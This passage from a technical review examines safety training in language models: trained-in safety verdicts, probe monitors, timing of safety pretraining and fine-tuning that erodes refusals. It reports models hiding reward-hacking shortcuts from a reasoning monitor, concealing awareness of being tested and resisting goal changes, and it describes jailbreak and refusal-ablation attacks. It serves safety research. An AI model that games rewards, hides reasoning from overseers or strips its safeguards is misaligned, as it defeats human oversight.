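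$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-U(V(h))\rVert^2.$$

Only the copies learn, so this is still an attached monitor, though a far larger one than a probe. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, even in its written reasoning.

The objective rewards descriptions that help rebuild an activation, but these descriptions may not be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

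### Safety Reflection Pretraining

The most thorough test of trained-in verdicts is Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method in *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026). It prepares the pretraining text as follows:

1. Software divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words, normally at the ends of sentences.
2. A safety classifier with 0.6 billion weights judges each segment.
3. The software inserts the verdict after the segment. This is either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category, such as violence.
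4. After an unsafe verdict, it adds a marker for the end of a text, so that the model learns to stop there.

The post-training conversations have the same format, with a verdict on the user's request at the start of each response and another after every segment. The finished model therefore checks the request, then writes one short segment at a time, checking each before it continues or stops. SafeLM, by contrast, uses randomly placed harm tags, which work much less well without its special search procedure.

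The researchers pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on a public collection of conversations that included safety examples. They compared it with a model trained the same way but without verdicts, and with SafeLM, which has the same architecture but was trained on about six times as many tokens. All three models refused nearly every harmful request that came without an attack.

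They then tried two types of attack. In a prefilled-answer attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. In an optimized-suffix attack, software searches for text to add to the request. A separate language model judged whether each reply complied. The table shows the percentage of replies that complied when the verdicts were included in different stages of training. DirectHarm4 and AdvBench are two sets of harmful requests.

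| Stages with verdicts | Prefilled answers | Optimized suffixes, DirectHarm4 | Optimized suffixes, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.24 | 21.19 | 35.70 |
| Pretraining only | 65.45 | 22.37 | 60.15 |
| Post-training only | 17.68 | 4.89 | 7.41 |
| Both | 7.47 | 2.89 | 1.56 |

The full method also beat SafeLM on all three tests. It averaged 46.8% on six tests of knowledge and common sense, slightly below the ordinary model's 47.6%. On 300 everyday requests, a judge rated 96.0% of its answers helpful, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 88.7% for SafeLM. But everyday requests are an easy test of over-refusal, because a model that flags too much is more likely to refuse harmless questions about drugs or weapons.

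After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model with verdicts complied with none of the harmful requests in the test. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with 7%, while both comparison models exceeded 75%. These results depend on the developer running the fine-tuning service. The researchers mixed about 30 of each model's own post-training examples into the new data and changed the conversation format so that their model would begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, its compliance rose to 20.75% after the mathematics fine-tuning and 79.5% after the harmful fine-tuning. The method therefore offers little protection for openly released weights.

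These comparisons don't include an attached monitor. The verdicts came from a classifier that a developer could run on the ordinary model's output, stopping the answer whenever the classifier flagged a passage. This would take noticeably more compute, since the classifier is about a third of the size of the main model, but it would need no new pretraining. Prefilling an answer also wouldn't directly change the classifier's output. The results so far show that trained-in verdicts are much better than no running check, but not that they are better than an attached monitor.

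### A synthetic medical world

*Beyond Safe Data* also argues that removing harmful text isn't enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. Web text is too messy for a clean test of this, so the researchers invented a world of compounds and medical outcomes and trained models with 135 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens describing it.

In this world, users may ask what a compound does, even if the answer is heart failure, because people need to know about side effects. They may also ask which compound produces a good outcome. The only forbidden questions are those that ask which compound would cause a harmful outcome. But a model trained on "drug B leads to heart failure" has the fact it needs to answer such a question, even if it never saw the fact stated in reverse.

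The table gives attack success rates from *Beyond Safe Data*, in percent. The fine-tuning used only permitted questions.

| Treatment of the forbidden statements | Prefilled-answer attack | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Removed, with verdicts added to the remaining text | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model with verdicts scored 75.0% on those questions, so the verdicts gave most of the stricter filter's safety without the loss of useful knowledge.

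The experiment is good evidence against relying on filters alone. It is less informative about how well verdicts would work elsewhere, because harm in the experiment's world has an exact definition, based on the direction of a question and a fixed list of outcomes, and real requests are rarely so easy to classify.

### How much comes from pretraining

Most of the protection on real text came from post-training. Under prefilled-answer attacks, including verdicts only in post-training lowered compliance from 64.2% to 17.7%, and also including them in pretraining lowered it to 7.5%. Post-training alone achieved 82% of the total reduction under these attacks, and 89% and 83% in the two suffix tests.

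Adding verdicts to pretraining still matters for a developer who already uses them in post-training. It removed 58% of the remaining successful prefilled-answer attacks, and 41% and 79% of the successful suffix attacks.

Including verdicts only in pretraining did not help, and on AdvBench that model did much worse than the ordinary one. Its post-training conversations had no verdicts, which taught it to answer without checking itself. A developer who buys or downloads a base model pretrained this way would have to keep using the verdict format afterwards to get any benefit.

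Adding verdicts to pretraining improved the model's judgment, as the path of the gradient would suggest. In a test, the model with verdicts only in post-training recognized 80.4% of harmful responses, while the model with verdicts in both stages recognized 91.2%. Some of this gain may come from labeling more responses unsafe, since the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 97.8% to 94.9%. But F1, which combines the two measures, still rose from 88.2% to 93.0%. In the attack tests, the model with verdicts in both stages was also less likely to stop giving verdicts.

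The number of labeled verdicts is a simpler explanation for the gain than their timing. One verdict per 100 words comes to several hundred million verdicts over 100 billion tokens, far more than post-training could supply. The same uncertainty affects the early-feedback experiments of Korbak and colleagues. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a probe on an ordinary model's activations with equally many labels. If the probe recognized harmful responses just as well, the extra labels would explain the gain and the backbone wouldn't need to change.

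The results were rather different in the synthetic world. Prefilled-answer attacks using the more damaging of two fixed openings succeeded 44.2% of the time when only post-training included verdicts, compared with 7.6% when both stages did. They succeeded 30.6% of the time against the filtered model without any verdicts, so including verdicts only in post-training didn't help there.

Model size may account for part of the difference. *Beyond Safe Data* tested its method on real text with models of 135 million to 4 billion weights. Including verdicts in both pretraining and post-training gave the best results at every size, but among models with verdicts only in post-training, the larger ones were much better classifiers. Larger models may learn the task well from fewer examples, in which case the advantage of including verdicts in pretraining could shrink further at the scale of current commercial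 systems. The researchers suggest saving money by putting verdicts only in a later part of the pretraining text, but they haven't tested this.

### Penalizing what a monitor reads

A monitor that can detect bad behavior could also provide a training signal against it, but using it this way is dangerous. Suppose a model is learning to write software by reinforcement learning. An honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4, and a shortcut that tricks the tests always earns 1. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

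| Behavior | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty raises the model's gain from staying silent about a shortcut from 0 to 0.8. It also makes an honest attempt score higher than a shortcut the model admits to, so some training runs will produce more honest attempts. But an unmentioned shortcut still earns the highest reward, and a model that tries it often enough will learn to prefer it.

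Google found evidence of this in a small training run where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run contributed to no production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common over the course of training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its text. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

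If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and only about 80 of the 126. A developer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a fall of about a tenth and concluded that the penalty was working, although shortcuts had actually risen by about a quarter.

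Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can produce those by itself. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

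OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%. When OpenAI penalized another model's reasoning during training, that model cheated less but didn't stop, and OpenAI lost its best means of detecting the remaining cheating because the model no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

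Written reasoning is incomplete even without such a penalty. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answers to match a hint in a 2025 Anthropic experiment, it acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time. Activations might be a more reliable basis for a penalty because the model must use them to compute its answer, but it can often leave a thought unwritten. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that detectors that stay reliable under this kind of pressure could help produce aligned models as well as catch misaligned ones.

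That argument holds only if the gradient $(p-y)w$ doesn't reach the backbone. If it does, training can move an activation along the probe's direction without changing the behavior that the probe was meant to detect. A developer can't tell from the probe's own score whether this has happened, so anyone who wants to train against one monitor should measure success with a second that isn't used in training.

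Reinforcement learning could accidentally put the same pressure on trained-in verdicts. Their labels are fixed during pretraining, but the finished model generates the verdicts as part of its output, and an unsafe verdict ends the answer. If reinforcement learning rewards completed tasks, the model loses reward whenever it gives an unsafe verdict on a useful task, even if the verdict is correct, so training could gradually make it call everything safe. *Beyond Safe Data* used only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, so its results don't address this risk. A developer could reduce the risk by excluding the verdict tokens from the reinforcement-learning update, but the verdicts would still depend on backbone weights that the update changes. An attached probe also depends on those weights, but a developer can refit it afterwards in a few hours.

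### What a second monitor adds

Using both an attached monitor and trained-in verdicts seems an obvious solution. How much the second check adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a fraction $q$ of harmful requests, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The fraction that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss})=q^2+\rho\,q(1-q).$$

The term $q^2$ is the result for independent checks, and the rest comes from the definition of correlation. With $q=0.1$, the expression becomes $0.01+0.09\rho$. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, two independent checks would let 10 through, two checks with a correlation of 0.5 would let 55 through, and two identical checks would let 100 through, the same as one check alone.

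A weaker monitor can be the better addition if its misses are less correlated with those of the first. If the first monitor misses 10% of harmful requests, adding one that independently misses 30% lets 3% past both. Adding one that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first monitor's, lets 5.5% past both.

Two independent monitors give more protection than two identical ones, but they also block more harmless requests. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and either one can block an answer, independent monitors block almost 2% of those requests, while identical ones block only 1%.

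Two monitors tend to share mistakes when they share labels, activations or weights. A probe trained on the same classifier's labels as the model would learn many of the same errors, and it would read activations that those labels had shaped. If the backbone didn't represent some kind of harm, the probe and the model would both miss it. A separate language model from another developer, trained on labels from another source, should share fewer of the model's mistakes. However, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that monitors are now the main oversight of AI agents working inside many AI companies, and that these companies often build the monitors from their own internal models.

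A developer can estimate the correlation by running both monitors on the same labelled requests and counting how many they both miss. The estimate holds only for requests like those in the test. Attackers look for requests that get past every safeguard, so two monitors that seem nearly independent on ordinary harmful requests may be much less independent under attack. The test set should therefore include attacks designed to evade both monitors.

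## How early does the training have to begin?

A developer who trains safety into the backbone has to decide when to start. Starting late makes the training much easier to revise but may make it less effective. The experiments by Korbak and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues can't settle the question, because their early runs also used far more safety text. Two studies from 2026 examine the starting point more closely, and their results seem at first to disagree.

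### Critical periods

The belief that early training matters most draws heavily on biology. If a kitten can't see through one eye in its first months, its sight in that eye may never become normal. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred pictures for varying numbers of passes through the data, then on sharp pictures for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the finished network made up to three times as many errors as one trained only on sharp pictures. A 40-pass period of blur did the most damage when it began around the 30th pass, and had little or no effect when it began later in training.

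The researchers connected this to the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output depends on its current weights $w$:

$$\operatorname{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $p_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to label $y$ for picture $x$. The quantity rises steeply early in training and then falls, even while accuracy improves a little. Sensitivity to blur follows the same curve. Achille and colleagues conclude that the network forms its strong connections in the first phase and hardly rearranges them afterwards.

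But some early faults did no lasting harm. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels soon recovered once the data was correct. Shuffled labels affect only the last step, from features to answers, and that step seems easy to relearn. Refusal training also attaches a new answer to something the model already represents, so by this analogy it could come late. Values may depend on features that form earlier, so the analogy is less useful for them.

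*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical learning periods in networks that only multiply their input by a series of matrices. In these networks, the periods depend mainly on the number of layers and the structure of the data, so they could in principle occur in language models too.

The most direct test in language models found no critical period in ordinary training. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models on pairs of languages. They kept the amount of text in each language the same and changed only when the second language began. The models learned the second language as well or better when it came after the first, and they forgot the first when its text stopped. People show the opposite pattern on both counts. The researchers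 could produce a critical period only by adding a penalty for changing the weights that mattered to the first language. Coming first did not protect the first language from being forgotten, which counts against the idea that early values will last just because they were learned first.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60%

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, published in January 2026, Sam, Goyal and colleagues tested when to start using the methods from SafeLM. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They added the rewritten harmful pages and the refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and one of two sets of runs also included harm tags. Before that point, each model was trained only on text rated as safe. A fourth model, labelled 100%, was trained only on such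 text throughout.

The researchers generated answers with ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, and with Safe Beam Search, SafeLM's tag-guided search. The table shows which starting points gave the safest model.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Tag-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
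| Attack with an optimized suffix | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling, which agrees with the results for SafeLM.

Some later papers, including one by Minder and colleagues, cite this study as evidence that starting safety training earlier makes models more robust. But under ordinary sampling, the model whose safety training started at 0% was never clearly the best. The paper is also inconsistent about the best time to start. For the models with extra mathematics training, its text favors 20%, one caption gives 0% or 20%, and the discussion gives 20% to 60%. The error margins come from repeated sampling of answers, so they don't measure how much a second training run would have differed.

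Starting earlier did make safe and unsafe text easier to separate, especially with harm tags, when Sam and colleagues trained linear probes on 500 safe and 500 unsafe passages. This is to be expected, because the probes' labels came from the same family of safety ratings as the tags, and the models that started earlier had been trained to predict the tags for longer. It also explains why the tag-guided search worked best with a start at 0%, at least without an optimized attack.

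Models that began the training at 0% or 20% also complied slightly more often with harmless requests. Average accuracy on seven ability tests hardly changed, but accuracy on trivia questions fell from 12.7% with a start at 0% to 10.0% at 20% and 5.8% at 60%. Perhaps the rewritten pages contained facts that the safe pages lacked.

Sam and colleagues suggest that safety text may teach shallow rules if it arrives before the model has a good grasp of language. They didn't test this, and the amount of safety text offers another explanation. If $T$ is the total number of tokens, $s$ the starting point as a fraction of training, and $f$ the share of safety text from then on, the model sees

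$$n=f(1-s)T$$

tokens of safety text. Starting at 20% leaves 80% of the full amount, and starting at 60% leaves 40%. The researchers reply that more safety text didn't consistently make the models safer. That rules out a simple rule that more is better, but a moderate amount might work best whenever it arrives, as with the 4chan posts in the experiment by Li and colleagues. To test timing alone, the model that started at 60% would have needed safety text 2.5 times as dense.

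Starting the safety training later also delayed the model's exposure to harmful content. The model that started 60% of the way through pretraining had until then trained on 360 billion tokens of text rated as safe, and the first harmful material in its training was rewritten or tagged. An ordinary base model trains on harmful material from the start. The study therefore doesn't show whether starting at 60% is early enough for an ordinary base model.

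### Reflections from the first token

Minder and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, whose full version appeared in August 2026. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and power. A language model then read web documents up to a random point and wrote a short first-person reflection, citing the articles that applied. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and were inserted at those points in about 10% of documents. Half of these documents, by length, were rated harmful and half harmless. The model being trained could not see the reflection when it predicted the text that followed.

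The reflections made up only about 0.5% of the 500 billion training tokens. Generating them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining the larger, 3-billion-weight model. A developer can reuse the reflections in later runs as long as the constitution stays the same.

The main comparison is between a model that saw the reflections throughout pretraining and one that saw them only in midtraining. Write $d$ for a document, $r_d$ for its reflection and $d_{\text{before}}$ for the text before the reflection. By the end, both models have trained on the same objective:

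$$J=\sum_d\log\pi_\theta(d)+\sum_d\log\pi_\theta(r_d\mid d_{\text{before}}).$$

The early model learns the documents and their reflections together. The late model learns the documents during ordinary pretraining, then processes the annotated ones again in midtraining and learns only their reflections. Both models have the same amount of safety text to learn from, which removes the main weakness of the earlier comparisons.

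Of the three other models, one had no reflections, one had no training on harmful documents, and one had reflections in both stages. All five then got the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about safety.

The early and late models aren't perfectly matched. Midtraining on the reflections took about 73,000 steps for the larger model, compared with 25,000 for the ordinary final stage it replaced, because the software put each annotated document in its own sequence. If anything, the extra steps should have helped the late model. But the learning rate fell to zero during this stage, while the early model learned most of its reflections at the full rate.

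The first test of values has 678 multiple-choice questions about what to do in a given situation. All four options sound defensible, but only one follows the constitution, which the model doesn't see. A harder subset contains 217 questions that a small reference model usually got wrong.

The second test uses published dilemmas that the training data never targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get it. Minder and colleagues measured how often each model preferred an action labelled as risky, such as deceiving or seeking power. They audited the benchmark's labels, found that only 43% were clearly correct, and kept only those dilemmas. The models ranked in the same order on the full set.

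The table shows the early model's lead over the late one in percentage points.

| Test | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard constitution questions | about 7 | 14 |

On the full set of constitution questions, the lead stayed about the same. The larger early model scored 66.7% and the ordinary model 55.2%. The late model did little better than the ordinary one.

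The growing lead is the strongest evidence so far for starting at the first token, but it comes from two scales that differ in both model size and amount of text. The confidence intervals also don't account for differences between training runs. At the smaller scale, all five models chose the risky action in 63% to 67% of dilemmas, so the effect on those choices appeared almost entirely in the larger runs.

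With the early start, the larger model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the ordinary and late models preferred learning and creativity, which the constitution never mentions. But the ordinary model did best in one category of risk: it was the least likely to resist people who wanted to change its behavior or goals. Developers who want a model to have firm values but remain correctable may need to check for such resistance.

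Midtraining alone protected against jailbreaks at least as well as an early start. In a preliminary report on the smaller model, the early start had a slight advantage. Readers objected that the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Minder and colleagues largely agreed that the tests were too easy to distinguish the two approaches. The full paper added harder attacks, and the advantage didn't reappear. The strongest of these attacks used another language model to keep rewriting the prompt in response to refusals. This attack succeeded on an average of 45% of requests across the five models, and reflections helped less against it than against the other strong attacks.

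### Persona binding

The early model was barely ahead before post-training. Its base model answered 52.1% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary base model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap on risky choices was 2.8 points, and post-training widened it to 18.2 points.

Minder and colleagues explain this with what they call persona binding. Pretraining on the reflections gives the model a character with certain values, and post-training has to connect the assistant to that character. In their standard post-training, the model that wrote the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers, using the same constitution. When they used the original answers to the same prompts instead, the early model lost its particular advantage on risky choices. Attacks on the model with reflections in both stages succeeded 39% of the time after post-training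 on the original answers and 12% after post-training on the matching ones.

A similar delayed effect occurs outside safety. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on web text, then on text about music, then on instructions. After the second stage, models that had been trained on some music text in the first stage did about as well on music as models that hadn't, but after the third stage they often did much better. A developer who compares starting points by testing the base model, or by testing right after the training in question, could therefore miss most of the difference.

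To check that values from pretraining reach the assistant, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, and repeated this for five articles. On prompts that called for the missing article, the early model still cited it 21% as often as it did after full post-training. The ordinary model never cited it, but nothing in that model's training indicated that the article existed. The test shows that something learned in pretraining carries over into the assistant's answers. It was not run on the late model, so it doesn't show whether an early start matters for this.

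### Disabling refusals and adding chemistry

The researchers then tried to break the finished models. They computed a refusal direction $\hat r$ of length one from harmful and harmless prompts and removed it from each weight matrix $W$ whose output feeds into the model's main stream of activations:

$$W'=W-\hat r\hat r^\top W.$$

After this change, these matrices can no longer add anything along $\hat r$. All five models became easy to jailbreak, and those trained on reflections lost the most robustness. Both models with an early start kept their lead on constitution questions and risky choices, although their scores fell.

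Minder and colleagues conclude that values sit deeper in the model than refusals. But they removed the direction that best broke refusals while keeping ordinary answers coherent, so it is unsurprising that refusals were affected more. A fairer test would also find and remove the direction that most affects the choices in the dilemmas.

A fairer test replaces the usual chat format with a plain list of questions and answers, which doesn't single out refusals. This change also destroyed the resistance to jailbreaks and hardly changed the measured values. However, the values tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers scored them from the probabilities of the options. A model can give the right option the highest probability and still write something else when it answers freely.

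Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened both kinds of safety. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting early gave no clear protection. Scores on the values tests fell for every model, but the models that started early stayed ahead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training (5% of the new data) brought attack success back to about 2% and recovered most of the loss in values scores. This worked for every model, including the one that was never trained on reflections. For a developer who controls all later training, replaying old safety data is a far cheaper way to preserve refusals than a new pretraining run.

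### The timing studies compared

| Study | Scale | What the comparison held equal | What it measured | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million weights, 3.3 billion tokens | Total text | Leaks of personal data | The beginning, but with up to 11 times as much feedback |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights, 550 billion tokens | Ordinary text and post-training | Misaligned choices | Beginning and end about equal, with 11 times as many documents in the early run |
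| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion weights, 600 billion tokens | Total text and its sources | Harmful answers | 20% to 60% with ordinary sampling, usually 0% with tag-guided search |
| *Beyond Safe Data* | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | Ordinary text and post-training | Success of attacks | Pretraining, continued in post-training, but with far more verdicts |
| Minder and colleagues | 1.7 and 3 billion weights, 100 and 500 billion tokens | All the text learned, and post-training | Values and jailbreaks | The beginning for values, midtraining for jailbreaks |

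Only the last study in the table used the same safety text for the early and late models. It tested just two starting points, the first token and the end of pretraining. Sam and colleagues tested points in between, but they didn't measure values or test any start later than 60% of the way through pretraining. Nobody has shown that values need to be present from the first token rather than from the halfway point. The difference matters because a developer who could start halfway would save half the pretraining compute on every revision.

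Research on ordinary skills also gives different answers for different material. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) advises developers to add text from a specialist field "as early in training as possible". *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that changing only the last stage gave 67% of the best schedule's benefit for mathematics, 46% for following instructions and all of it for code, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best time varies this much among skills, it could well vary between refusals and values too.

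### Can refusals wait while values can't?

The simplest explanation that reconciles the studies is that developers can add refusals late but must establish priorities among values early. A model that already represents harm needs to learn very little in order to refuse, as the rank-1 adapters showed. But conflicts between honesty and kindness come up in many kinds of text, and a model may need to practise resolving them throughout pretraining. The results of Minder and colleagues fit this explanation, as do those of Sam and colleagues, who measured harmful answers and found little reason to begin at the start of pretraining.

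Other studies fit it less well. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, brief training on documents at the end of pretraining greatly reduced misaligned choices much like the ones in the dilemmas. In the dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues, the model learned the charter only in midtraining, yet it kept following the charter even as the favored crew became more expensive relative to the cheapest one. This looks very much like a priority learned late in training.

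The priority was fragile, since a few contrary examples in fine-tuning overturned it. Values learned early might be harder to overturn, but Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on chemistry data unrelated to the constitution, not on examples that contradict it.

Refusals can also benefit from early training. In *Beyond Safe Data*, a model that had learned to give verdicts only in post-training quickly stopped giving them when it was fine-tuned on harmful examples. It kept giving them for longer when its pretraining had also included verdicts.

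How closely the training text resembles the test may matter more than whether the test concerns refusals or values. Late training worked well for Tice and colleagues, whose documents closely matched the test questions, and on jailbreak tests, which resemble the safety examples in post-training. Early training had its largest lead when the training text was reflections on ordinary web pages and the test used very different situations, such as an AI system hiding the results of a drug trial. Early training might therefore mainly help a model apply a lesson in unfamiliar situations. A developer could test this by giving a model documents about such dilemmas late in training and seeing whether the lead disappears.

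The design of the late stage could also be responsible. The late model learned only the reflections in midtraining, because it had already learned the documents. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, Minder and colleagues used reflections from the first token but stopped the model from learning the text of the harmful documents around them. That model's score on the constitution questions fell almost to that of the ordinary model. The benefit may therefore come from learning a document and its reflection together. If so, a late stage that trained on both the text and the reflections of new documents might work much better.

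Late reflections may also have failed because both models in the study by Minder and colleagues, which had fewer than 4 billion weights, were too small to apply them. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining on up to 50 million tokens did not change the behavior of a model with 4 billion weights, but late documents did change the behavior of their models with 12 billion or more. If size is the reason, the advantage of starting early would shrink in large models, although it grew between the two sizes that Minder and colleagues tested.

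## Does installed safety last through later training?

Most released models go through more training. A company might fine-tune one on its own customer records, or the developer might add a long course of reinforcement learning. Such training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also deliberately train the model to stop refusing. A safety method can withstand training that isn't meant to weaken it and still fail against deliberate removal, so the evidence for each needs separate treatment.

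### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made accidental loss of safety training widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. Deliberately harmful training data removed most of the safety training very quickly. Ordinary instruction-following data also weakened it, though less. They point out that someone who fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students might trust its original safety training and never notice the change.

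In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. They trained the models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Some of the models had first received extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
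|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Training on 100 examples in batches of 20, with five passes through the data, takes only 25 updates. Llama's MMLU score still fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, though Guo and colleagues describe the damage to other abilities as mild. Such a large loss after so little training suggests that the learning rate was too high. Qwen lost less than five points and still became unsafe, so general damage can't fully explain the loss of safety.

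At first, LoRA protected both models much better than full fine-tuning did, but its protection weakened as the data grew. Its learning rate was four times the rate for full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times as high. The comparison therefore probably makes LoRA look more protective than it is.

A few safety examples restored the refusals. Ten reduced attack success to zero in a model trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A model that had lost its concept of harm would probably need more. Guo and colleagues also translated each layer's activations into the words they would produce. After the harmless training, the signal for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance words rose earlier and higher.

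They then copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, and concluded that the last layer is the main cause of the change. But only a rescaling step and one matrix separate that activation from the output, so copying it would nearly always reproduce the safe model's first word, wherever in the network the damage was.

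Harmless data can have the same effect on models that process sound. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers selected the recordings rather than drawing them at random, so an ordinary customer might see a smaller increase.

### A few tokens deep

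One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models behind them. They gave both models a harmful request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer, $y_{<k}$, and measured how much the predictions for the next token differed:

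$$D_k=\sum_t \pi_{\text{chat}}(t\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(t\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(t\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. $D_k$ was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once an answer had a harmful opening, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

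Conversely, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Base models are trained on text that contains many refusals, and text that starts as a refusal seldom goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore nearly minimize its loss by making a few opening words more likely.

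The usual training doesn't discourage this shortcut. Example answers written by people don't start by helping with a crime and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several attacks.

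Shallow safety training is still common. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a method that introduces the training examples in stages. Over the first 128 tokens, total suppression of unsafe text was about three times as high with staged training as with standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. Both methods are forms of post-training, so developers can make refusals deeper without a new pretraining run.

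A model may also detect harm in its answer and still continue writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text, more clearly as the response got longer. The activations at ordinary words in the response gave a much weaker signal.

### Elasticity

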